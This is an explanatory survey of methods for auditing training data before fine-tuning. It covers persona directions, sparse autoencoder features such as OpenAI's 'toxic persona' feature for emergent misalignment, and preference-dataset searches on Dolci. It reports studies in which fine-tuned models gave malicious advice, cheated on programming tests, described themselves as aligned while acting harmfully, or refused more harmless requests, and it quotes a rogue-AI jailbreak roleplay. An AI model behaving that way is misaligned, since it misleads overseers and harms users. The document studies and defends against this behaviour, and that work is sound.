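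A dataset's average score does not depend on its number of rows, so it cannot determine the size of the change. Random samples of Dolly should have about the same average whatever their size. Yet Llama 3.1 reached an attack success rate of 21.5% after training on 1,000 random rows and 80.5% after training on 10,000. For Llama 3 trained on Alpaca, the rate instead fell from 36.75% to 23.75%. To forecast the change from a score, an auditor would need results from earlier training runs of similar length on the same model.

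The choice of model also matters for ranking. When Paulo and colleagues filtered bad advice by influence, the scores worked best on the model that had produced them. Those scores came from gradients, not projections, but the result is a reason to compute projections with the target model rather than a smaller substitute.

### Whether a direction measures the trait it is named after

Screening with persona directions makes sense only if the directions correspond to something stable in the model. Directions from early in OLMo 3's pretraining still steered the finished assistant, which is encouraging, but they changed as pretraining continued. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining.

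This makes steering a weak test of how accurately a direction measures a trait. If a direction 73 degrees away from the final one can still make a model more sycophantic, successful steering shows only that a direction is related to sycophancy. Two directions that both steer the model could rank the same datasets differently, so an auditor needs evidence that projections onto a direction track the trait in text.

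The method does not work for some traits. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to build directions for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the model already showed it strongly and steering added little, steerable if steering raised it from a lower level, and intractable if the procedure gave no usable result.

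| Target model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

One of the six intractable traits in gpt-oss-20b was "evil". The model refused to write evil answers when the instruction contained that word, so there were no evil answers to average into a direction. A direction taken from a fine-tuned variant worked in the original model, although some refusals still appeared in its written reasoning. DataShield avoids the problem by taking harmful answers from an existing dataset, so the target model only has to process them. The models that refuse most firmly to show a bad trait may therefore need examples from elsewhere before anyone can screen data for it.

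The natural traits include trustworthiness and ethical conduct, which a developer would want to protect from a bad dataset. Zeng and colleagues steered only towards each trait, so their results show that these traits have little room to rise, but not whether a negative projection difference would predict a loss of trustworthiness.

A direction that steers a model well can still be a poor measure of real text. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) studied replies to people who had asked for personal advice online. The researchers ran replies from several versions of OLMo 3 7B through the standard instruction-tuned model and projected the activations onto directions for seven traits. A judge model had labelled which replies made pushback against the user's account central to the advice and which contained no pushback.

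The sycophancy direction was only slightly better than chance at separating replies with pushback, which one would expect to score lower, from replies without it (AUROC 0.57). AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the same collection, the impoliteness direction separated replies that showed contempt from those that did not with an AUROC of 0.98.

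The sycophancy result may slightly understate how well the direction detects sycophancy, since a reply can lack pushback without being sycophantic, such as when the person needs comfort or practical help. But steering gave a similar result. Steering the model away from sycophancy raised the rate of constructive pushback only from 16% to 20% in cases that called for it. Steering with a direction built from replies with and without pushback raised that rate to 39%, but also raised unneeded pushback from 1% to 5%. Kumar and colleagues describe these steering tests as exploratory, partly because they included some of the cases used to build the second direction.

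The difference between the two AUROC figures suggests that directions may capture tone more reliably than judgement, though two traits are too few to establish a rule. Contempt shows in a reply's wording, but whether a reply challenges a user who needs it depends on the user's situation. An auditor should therefore test each direction on labelled text similar to the dataset before relying on it. In this case, a low sycophancy score would have been weak evidence that the replies challenged anyone.

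### The need to name the trait

Every persona direction starts with someone choosing a trait, so the method suits known concerns, such as sycophancy in a customer-service model, but not changes nobody has thought of. The online essay *where do llm values come from* notes the same limit in a related method, which predicts unintended behaviour from data but requires the user to know the type of behaviour.

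Auditors can partly compensate by testing for many traits. Once they have computed a dataset's activations, each additional direction requires only one more dot product per answer, so scoring against hundreds takes little more time than scoring against one. Building and checking the directions takes more work, and testing more of them produces more false alarms. If harmless datasets cross each direction's threshold 5% of the time, a harmless dataset scored against 500 directions would be flagged on about 25 of them by chance.

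Even a long list of traits would omit some that seem unrelated to the data. For example, an auditor reviewing Graham and colleagues' wellness-style food-safety answers would have had little reason to build a direction for pushback against delusions, the trait those answers weakened. A sparse autoencoder provides thousands of directions without anyone naming them first, so auditors can look for changes they didn't think to list.

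## Features for misaligned characters found with sparse autoencoders

In June 2025, OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for the internal changes behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They compared about two million directions before and after fine-tuning, without first choosing a trait to look for. The direction that best controlled the misbehaviour was most active on quotations from war criminals, fictional villains and misogynists.

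### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Each unit of the network, with its direction, is called a feature. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the type that OpenAI later applied to GPT-4o. Given an activation x, the autoencoder computes a strength for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

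z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

It then rebuilds the activation from the features that remain:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

Here W_enc is a learned matrix, b is a learned offset, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is its direction. Training adjusts all of these to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

Suppose there are only three features: cookery with direction (1, 0, 0), French with (0, 1, 0) and sarcasm with (0, 0.6, 0.8). If b is zero and the encoder uses the same directions, the activation (4, 3, 4) gives strengths of 4, 3 and 5. With k = 2, the autoencoder keeps cookery and sarcasm, and 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) rebuilds the activation exactly. A plain projection would also have given French a strength of 3, but only because the French direction overlaps with the sarcasm direction. Limiting the number of active features helps separate traits that a persona direction might mix.

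Researchers label each feature after training by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, but these labels can be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that responded to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an automatic scoring method gave a high score to the explanation that it responded to every "stop".

Sparse autoencoders also reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly, so an auditor who looks only at features will miss whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

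### Comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025; later at ICLR 2026) trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, allowing 64 active features per token. They used pretraining text because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining.

GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. It then wrote one set of correct answers, one with obvious errors and one with subtle errors. Fine-tuning on any of the incorrect datasets made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, so a reviewer who removed only the obvious errors would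 leave the more harmful kind.

To find the features responsible, the researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They ranked all features by how much their average activation rose in nine models trained on obviously bad advice or insecure code, and kept the top 1,000.

A feature can become more active without causing misbehaviour, so the researchers tested the features' effects by steering. They added each of the 1,000 directions to the original GPT-4o at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. They then adjusted the strength for each one, allowing at most 10% of answers to be incoherent, and narrowed the set to ten features. Steering towards these features made the original model misaligned, and steering away from them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

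### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang and colleagues named the strongest of the ten, feature #10, the "toxic persona" feature. Its number is its place in the ranking. One of the pretraining passages that activated it most was a transcript of two German airmen laughing about wartime attacks on civilians. OpenAI's summary of the work also shows a character in Harry Potter fan fiction who plots to trap Harry into marriage, and a man who boasts of a foolproof system for seducing women.

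In ordinary chat data, the feature activated on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. It activated most on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without morals, and its peak activation distinguished these from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. The researchers therefore interpret the feature as representing a character rather than a single trait such as rudeness.

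Steering GPT-4o towards the feature made it write like a comically evil character. When asked which historical event it would change, it proposed enslaving and killing more Native Americans for profit. Steering in the opposite direction almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but was less effective in the one trained on bad legal advice. At steering strengths high enough to cause misalignment, some answers broke off or stopped making sense.

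Characters other than the toxic persona were also involved. Six of the ten features were related to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice or scathing reviews. Steering with feature #10 made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase them. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of misbehaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures.

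Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakened some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examines the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. Many of those that could repair a misaligned model responded to advice, explanations or the answers in question-and-answer text. The one that fell furthest was most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Steering towards it reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, while keeping incoherent answers below 1%. However, steering away from many of these features caused little misalignment. An auditor who looked only for villainous features would miss this loss of ordinary assistant traits.

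### Why this is an early warning and not yet a screen

Wang and colleagues also tested how much incorrect data it takes to activate the toxic persona. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on several sets of 6,000 examples, each with a different mix of correct and incorrect ones.

| Incorrect data | Share at which feature #10 rose | Share at which misalignment appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Subtly wrong health advice | 5% | 25% |
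| Insecure code | 5% | 75% |

A rise in the feature's activation can reveal a change that standard questions miss. With 5% bad data, the activation had already risen substantially, while the usual test found no misaligned answers. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other evaluations.

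In all of these experiments, however, the researchers measured the feature in a model they had already fine-tuned. A developer could use the feature to stop a training run early or decide which model to audit more closely, but only after starting to train on the suspect data. Feature #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison, but this result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers had selected the feature using many of the same models.

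Another experiment did not need prompts that bring out the misbehaviour. The researchers took 100 examples from each of the nine datasets and compared feature activations on them before and after fine-tuning. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th among the features whose activation rose, and the three main sarcasm features ranked between 45th and 73rd. An auditor reading the labels of the top 100 might notice these features without knowing what to look for. But this comparison also requires the fine-tuned model.

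The experiment closest to a true screen used only the original GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues steered it towards the toxic persona and measured whether this made the answers in a dataset easier to predict. For a prompt x and answer y, the gain is:

gain = log P(y | x, steered model) − log P(y | x, original model)

If the gain is positive, training can fit the answer better by strengthening the feature. The formula has the same form as each row's term in the persona selection account, but the steered model replaces the malicious character and the original model replaces the Assistant.

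Steering improved the prediction of every bad-advice dataset and worsened it for almost all the good-advice ones. The researchers tested how well the improvement in prediction distinguished incorrect from correct advice. The area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for single examples and 0.91 when they averaged over 6,000.

This result is promising, but the test was easy. A fact-checker could also have separated the good advice from the bad, and the feature came from models fine-tuned on the same kinds of bad advice. The researchers did not try it on data as harmless as the old bird names, for which a villain feature would probably be the wrong one. Testing many features this way would also take more compute than projecting onto many directions, because each feature requires its own pass through the dataset.

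### Tracing features back to web documents

If these characters come from pretraining, some web documents should resemble them, and training on those documents might bring the characters out. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this in the open models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. For the Llama and Qwen models, they used SAEs from Arditi and Chen (2025), *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*.

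Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They compared it with a version trained on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes due only to the subject. Most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no obvious connection to alignment. The researchers used the features' labels to select 25 to 39 promising ones per model, then steered with each. About a fifth of those caused misalignment.

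The strongest feature was a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3. Steering towards it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after the most effective fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features from the same top 200 almost never had this effect, so the labels were informative. The size of a feature's rise did not correlate with how well steering worked. An auditor can therefore rank features by their rise to find candidates to examine, but cannot tell from the ranking which ones matter.

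The researchers then measured how strongly one million web documents activated 23 of the features that had caused misalignment. The four models' pretraining data is not public, so they used an open collection of similar material. The highest-ranked documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and political blog posts. The sarcasm features responded to documents that covered many subjects but shared a mocking tone. These rankings show what a feature responds to, but not that the model learned the feature from those documents.

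For three of the features, in three different models, Vetter and colleagues turned the documents into training data. In one version, a language model wrote a question to fit each document, and another cleaned up the text while preserving its content and tone. In a synthetic version, GPT-4o-mini used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The table gives the highest misalignment rates for Gemma 3, with its result on bad medical advice for comparison.

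| Training data for Gemma 3 27B | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, cleaned up | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Synthetic answers based on the documents | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Bad medical advice | 35.00% | 5.42% |

Training on the human-written text mainly made the models incoherent. The synthetic answers caused more misalignment and reduced coherence much less. The subject matter contributed to the misalignment, since synthetic answers based on random documents produced a misalignment rate of only 3.96% at the same learning rate.

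Wang and colleagues had also found little emergent misalignment from human-written data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerable code from real projects, poor answers to maths problems, and general questions and answers that were broken or violated content rules. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but they also became incoherent. Among the models that remained coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. Bad human data was only slightly worse than good human data, and not consistently, and feature #10 hardly responded.

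Having GPT-4o lightly rewrite the human answers reduced both incoherence and misalignment. This is compatible with Vetter and colleagues' finding that synthetic answers increased misalignment, because they generated new answers from documents they had selected for their resemblance to a villain. GPT-4o's edits were often barely noticeable, and the edited answers were still mostly just poor or wrong.

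Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether their synthetic data worked because it had a natural question-and-answer format or because a language model had written it. Some of OpenAI's human data also had a question-and-answer format, which suggests that the format alone is not enough. But that data was less malicious, so the comparison is inconclusive.

The human-written documents show how screening could raise false alarms. When Vetter and colleagues trained models on the raw documents, the intended feature rose in 21 of 23 cases, but the models did not become coherently misaligned. A dataset can therefore activate a villain feature, and even strengthen it through training, without giving the assistant a villain's character. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that synthetic answers do this more efficiently than web text.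 If so, an auditor should measure whether the assistant's answers in a dataset express the character, since a villain may also appear in a story the assistant is summarising.

### The dispute over the persona explanation

The steering experiments are the best evidence that something like a persona causes emergent misalignment. Researchers at two organisations found features for malicious characters in five models, and strengthening or weakening these features changed how the models answered unrelated questions. If fine-tuning causes this misalignment by strengthening such characters, developers could screen the data for them before training.

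There is also some evidence of a shared mechanism in attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice and ranked the heads by their contribution to misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with that of the original model reduced misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and by smaller amounts in the others. The test used only nine prompts, and a shared mechanism is not necessarily a persona.

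In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from training data. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and measured how far each was from the average training prompt in the original model's activation space. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering. Before fine-tuning, it was close to zero.

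When Li and colleagues instead instructed the original models to act evil, distance had no consistent relation to harm. They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch the model to a general evil persona. When they rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content, misalignment fell by about half on average. This drop is hard to explain by character alone, because a villain who gives bad medical advice should still be a villain when the same advice appears inside a program.

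The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts individual answers, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model. With the three advice datasets, prompts close to the training data were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to be harmful. Open-endedness did not explain the result for insecure code, however. Distance did not predict how harm changed when the researchers reworded a question or added random tokens.

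These results rule out a persona that appears equally in every context, but not one that training has tied to certain kinds of prompt, as in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. The distance measure could therefore help an auditor choose which prompts to test after training. Its main version cannot show whether a dataset is dangerous, because it uses only the training prompts and would give identical distances for secure and insecure answers to the same coding requests.

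Li and colleagues also found that misalignment directions can differ between datasets. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. In GPT-4o, by contrast, the toxic persona feature rose after training on both advice and code. A screen that relies on a direction found with one dataset may miss the danger in another, particularly in a different model.

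Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that training also damages the model's ability to play characters in general. They asked models to answer a questionnaire about moral values as each of 100 different people, repeating every question ten times. GPT-4o chose the ends of the rating scale for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code. Across four model families, a measure of how consistently a character gave the same answer fell by 75% after training on insecure code. The models' general knowledge did not detectably decline.

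However, consistency also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so fine-tuning itself caused much of the damage. Costa and Vicente present collapse as adding to the persona explanation rather than replacing it. If they are right, a screen that measures only which character a dataset favours will miss a loss of stability. Predicting that loss would require comparing the dataset with harmless data in the same format.

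A model that behaves badly in general may not describe itself as bad. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each model whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI fitted it better. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time, while those trained on insecure code, legal advice or security advice always chose the aligned one. Yet when asked each test question ten times, the legal and security models gave at least one harmful answer to more than 90% of the questions.

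A model with a single malicious character should describe itself as malicious, unless it is lying. But Weckauff and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular, so training may change one without much affecting the other. Developers checking a screen's prediction therefore need to test how the model behaves. If they only ask it about its character, a harmful model could describe itself as harmless and make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

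A single misalignment score may be too simple an outcome for a screen to predict. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight behaviours separately and reports that models with similar overall misalignment rates can differ greatly in which behaviours changed. One behaviour can also change a lot even when the overall rate is low. This agrees with the different mixtures of misbehaviour that Wang and colleagues found, and is a reason to forecast specific behaviours instead of an overall score.

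Some apparent changes of character may come from superficial properties of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to repair misaligned models almost at once, but differences in answer length largely explained this. After the researchers equalised the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. The researchers also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. Tests of a feature as a screen should therefore use good and bad datasets matched for length and format. Preference data makes some of this matching easier because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Researchers can also use an SAE to compare the chosen and rejected answers without a fine-tuned model.

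## Finding what a preference dataset rewards

An auditor can look for what tends to distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones in preference data. In June 2026, Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to do this, without naming a trait in advance, on Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 answer pairs that the research institute Ai2 used to train its OLMo 3 models. *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, reports among other findings that some pairs rewarded invented web links and others rewarded flattering people who asked nonsensical physics questions.

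### Why training follows the difference between answers

Preference training raises the probability of answers with a high reward, while a penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, and let r(x, y) be the reward for that answer. The best solution to this trade-off is a tilted version of the original model:

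π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means we rescale the results so the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model puts web links in 10% of its answers to a prompt, and the reward is 1 for an answer with links and 0 for one without. With β = 0.5, the tilt multiplies the odds of a link by e², or about 7.4, so the trained model puts links in about 45% of its answers.

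Dolci contains pairs of chosen and rejected answers, with no numerical rewards. DPO trains the model to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so the model learns mostly from the differences between them, including any that the dataset's makers did not intend to reward. If the chosen answers are more accurate but also tend to have more links, the model can fit the data partly by adding links.

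Bhalla and colleagues therefore split the reward into a sum of terms, one for each concept an answer might express:

log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) Σᵢ log cᵢ(x, y) + constant

The score cᵢ measures how strongly the answer expresses concept i, such as refusal or flattery. An auditor who could find the concepts with large terms in the sum would know what the dataset teaches. The sum treats concepts as independent, which caused problems when the researchers tried to remove some of them.

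### Searching from the answers

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's separate set of example answers. Before any preference training, they ran both answers of every pair through this model and recorded which of about 65,000 SAE features were active. Single features can be too narrow to represent a behaviour, so they combined features that tend to be active in the same texts into 814 groups.

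They then sorted the pairs into 512 clusters according to which groups were active in either answer, ignoring which answer was chosen. For example, if a user asks for a violent story in two pairs, and one pair rewards the story while the other rewards a refusal, both pairs belong in the same cluster because similar groups are active in their answers. The auditor can then check which kind of answer the cluster favours. If the researchers had clustered the pairs by what they reward, each cluster would have shown a consistent preference by construction.

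For each pair, every feature in a group scores +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen answer but not in the rejected one. It scores −1 in the reverse case and 0 otherwise. The average over the group is u, and the researchers compare it inside and outside each cluster:

Δ = mean u inside the cluster − mean u outside it

Suppose that, for a group of refusal features, u averages −0.20 among requests for violent stories and +0.05 elsewhere. The dataset then discourages refusal in this cluster but slightly encourages it elsewhere, and the difference, Δ, is −0.25.

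Subtracting the outside average removes differences that appear throughout the dataset. For example, chosen answers may be longer, and longer answers activate more features. But the subtraction would also hide flattery if every cluster rewarded it equally, so an auditor should check the raw differences as well.

Bhalla and colleagues filter out chance results by splitting the data into odd and even rows and calculating Δ for each half. They keep a result only if Δ has the same sign in both halves, and they rank it by the smaller of the two effects, so values of −0.28 and −0.22 would rank at 0.22. The sign test is weak on its own, since noise would pass about half the time and there are over 400,000 combinations of group and cluster. Ranking by the smaller effect probably does more to keep chance results off the top of the list. Goodfire also warns users of its public results viewer not to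 treat the significance scores as literal p-values.

### Searching from the prompts

Whether a dataset should reward refusals depends on what the model is asked to do. A developer may want it to refuse to help with a weapon, but refusing to give ordinary advice is a fault. Bhalla and colleagues therefore ran another search that starts from the prompts.

The method groups prompt features that tend to be active in the same prompts, and answer features whose chosen-minus-rejected differences rise and fall together. For each prompt group, it selects the prompts that express the group most strongly and compares the average difference between their chosen and rejected answers with the average for all other pairs. This produces conditional hypotheses. For example, one might be that chosen answers contain more praise than rejected ones when the question is about speculative physics, relative to the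 rest of the dataset.

GPT-5-mini labels each cluster, and a person reads the examples and decides whether the preference is a problem. This takes judgement, because the search also turns up preferences about ordinary subjects. For example, one group of features covers discussions of Judaism and Christianity.

An earlier method, *What's In My Human Feedback?*, also used sparse autoencoders to describe seven preference datasets without naming traits first. Bhalla and colleagues went further by training a model on the data to check their predictions. In a separate project on OLMo 2, Goodfire started from a harmful behaviour that had already appeared during preference training. The researchers ranked the training pairs by their likely contribution to it, then retrained the model after removing the top 30,000 or swapping their labels.

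### How well the predictions held up

To test the searches, the researchers trained the Llama model on Dolci's pairs with DPO. They gave the model prompts from Dolci before and after training, and measured how much each group of features changed in its answers. The search from the answers predicted these changes closely, with an R² of 0.9, compared with 0.58 for the search from the prompts. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the small size of the prompt clusters, since a typical one made up about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs.

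These correlations do not show that the method can predict behaviour far from the training data, because the test prompts came from Dolci. An equivalent test of a model trained on insecure code would have used coding prompts, and would have missed the model's praise for Nazis. The predictions and measurements also came from the same autoencoder, so both would miss any change it cannot represent. It reconstructed 83% of the variance in the model's activations on Dolci's pairs.

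*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that, on questions covered by the data, post-training exaggerated whatever imbalance of opinion the data contained. On questions the data did not cover, the model's preferences shifted in the same direction but by less. A prediction based on a dataset's own prompts might therefore get the direction of the shift right for related questions but overstate its size. These related questions are still much closer to the training data than politics is to faulty code.

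Bhalla and colleagues' search found many pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request and the rejected one refused, so they predicted that preference training would weaken the model's safeguards. They tested this on standard safety benchmarks, using prompts from outside Dolci, and the share of harmful responses rose from 15.7% to 21.7%. The share also rose in two OLMo models trained on Dolci and in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a different preference dataset, Tulu 3.

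In many of the responsible pairs, the prompt presents a harmful request as fiction. One prompt describes a world without ethics and asks the model to play a rogue AI and find a drug dealer, and the chosen answer does so. Ai2 (2026), which publishes Dolci, attributes part of the weakening to pairs of this kind. After training, the Llama model also complied with 98.8% of harmless requests, up from 88.8%, so training on the data seems to have made it more compliant in general.

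The search that started from the prompts led to four narrower predictions. For each prediction, the researchers wrote 100 test prompts modelled on the clusters they had found.

| Behaviour | Before preference training | After | After the best attempted fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the benchmark a description refers to | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Writing a crude genre of fan fiction (content score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
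| Invented links (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praising nonsensical physics questions (1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |

In the fan fiction, characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. Few developers would write a test for such stories, which is the main argument for searching without a list of traits.

The physics result shows how such a search can also help with a familiar trait like sycophancy. Preference training had little effect on scores across a broad set of sycophancy tests, and the researchers found few clearly sycophantic answers outside the physics cluster, so a single sycophancy score for the whole dataset might have missed the problem. But the researchers chose these cases because they were striking, so the results do not show how often a highly ranked hypothesis is wrong.

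Goodfire, which is building the method into its software platform, argues that the method measures what a model will learn, while using a language model to read the data produces only a guess. The published tests do not compare the two.

### Four responses to a flagged concept

Once an auditor has found an unwanted concept, the developer can change the data or change how the model learns from it. Bhalla and colleagues compare four responses:

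- **Filtering** removes the pairs that teach the concept, or excludes the individual tokens that express it from training.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "be very cheerful". The prompt then accounts for the cheerfulness, so the model has less reason to become cheerful in general. The developer leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.
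- **Steering during training** towards the concept makes the behaviour likely without any change to the weights, and the developer switches the steering off afterwards.
- **Reward correction**, which the researchers call reward shaping, subtracts the concept's contribution from the reward.

In DPO, reward correction adds one term to the loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β·Δθ + λ·Δs)

Each pair's effect on the model is proportional to 1 − σ(β·Δθ + λ·Δs), where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Δθ measures how far training has already raised the likelihood of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and Δs is the chosen answer's concept score minus the rejected answer's. At the start of training Δθ is zero, so without the correction term λ·Δs the factor is 0.5. If the chosen answer is much more cheerful and λ·Δs is 2, the factor falls to 0.12, and the model learns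 much less from the pair. A negative λ raises the factor for such a pair instead, and can teach the concept more strongly than the data alone would.

To compare the responses, the researchers altered about 5% of the data to teach a known trait. They did this separately for cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding positions on contested questions, and bringing up goblins. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote about 87,000 example answers and wrote 13,680 new pairs in which only the chosen answer showed the trait. The researchers altered the example answers too because preference training has little effect on a behaviour the model almost never shows. Under the tilt formula, training multiplies the behaviour's probability, and a tiny probability usually stays tiny when multiplied.

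Training on the altered data produced all five traits, and the goblin model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on a set of reasoning tests. Inoculation prompting, steering and reward correction during preference training all reduced the traits fairly consistently. Filtering tokens was less reliable for broad traits such as overconfidence, which aren't tied to particular words. The researchers did not test removing whole pairs, because deleting the planted pairs would have restored ordinary training.

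This experiment tested how well the method corrects a trait more than how well it finds one. The researchers knew which trait they had planted and built its direction from separate examples. Goodfire says its method also identified the goblins, but the paper does not report where they ranked in a search by someone who did not know about them.

The safeguards were a harder test because nobody had planted the problem. The table shows the share of harmful responses under the best setting the researchers found for each method.

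| Model | Before preference training | After | Filtering 5% of pairs | Steering | Reward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 9.4% | 1.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 11.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Tulu 3) | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 17.9% | 0.3% |

Reward correction prevented the most harm, but it made the models refuse more harmless requests. They complied with 80% to 96% of harmless requests, compared with 93% to 98% after filtering and at least 97% after ordinary preference training. A developer who mainly wants to undo the damage might reasonably prefer filtering. All three methods kept most of the gain in general ability.

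Steering worked poorly in the largest model when the researchers applied it to the chosen answers, but applying it to the rejected answers lowered the harmful share to 8.8%. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the researchers dropped it from this comparison. Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues suggest a further risk with inoculation prompting, since their models misbehaved again when a test question resembled the training prompts.

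None of the responses worked well on the four narrow behaviours, and only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Removing the fan-fiction cluster from the pairs left the score slightly higher, at 3.91. Bhalla and colleagues think such behaviours are too closely tied to others in the data, such as writing fan fiction in general. They saw the same problem with formatting. For example, when they tried to reduce only bold text, the model also used fewer tables and emojis. Using SAE features to detect a style limited these side effects better than other detection methods did, but it also reduced the targeted style less.

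A stronger correction does not solve the problem either. For general sycophancy, a large correction lowered the model's accuracy and still left sycophancy at or above its level before preference training. When the researchers used the same technique to make a model more playful, the strongest setting lowered average accuracy by 10.7 percentage points.

The fan fiction may also have persisted because the model had already learned it. The researchers used a version of the search that doesn't need rejected answers and found a much larger cluster of these stories in the example answers from the earlier stage of OLMo's training. They do not report how accurately this version predicts the effects of training. Its accuracy matters because most datasets known to change a model's character, including the insecure code and the old bird names, have no rejected answers to compare.

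## Simulating training by injecting the dataset's average activation

An auditor can run any dataset, with or without rejected answers, through the target model and record the model's activations. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using those activations to predict how fine-tuning on the dataset would change the model's behavior. The method averages the activations over the dataset and adds a multiple of that average to the original model's activations while it answers test questions. The resulting answers serve as the prediction. In the paper's main experiment, the method got the direction of change right for three of four preferences but badly underestimated the largest change.

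### How the injection works

The model first reads each of the n rows in the dataset. At every layer l, the auditor records the activation hᵢ,ₗ at the last token of row i, which can serve as a summary because the model computes it after processing the rest of the row. The auditor then averages over the rows:

h̄ₗ = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ,ₗ

While the model answers the test questions, the auditor adds the average to its activations aₗ at every layer, multiplied by a strength α:

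aₗ ← aₗ + α · h̄ₗ

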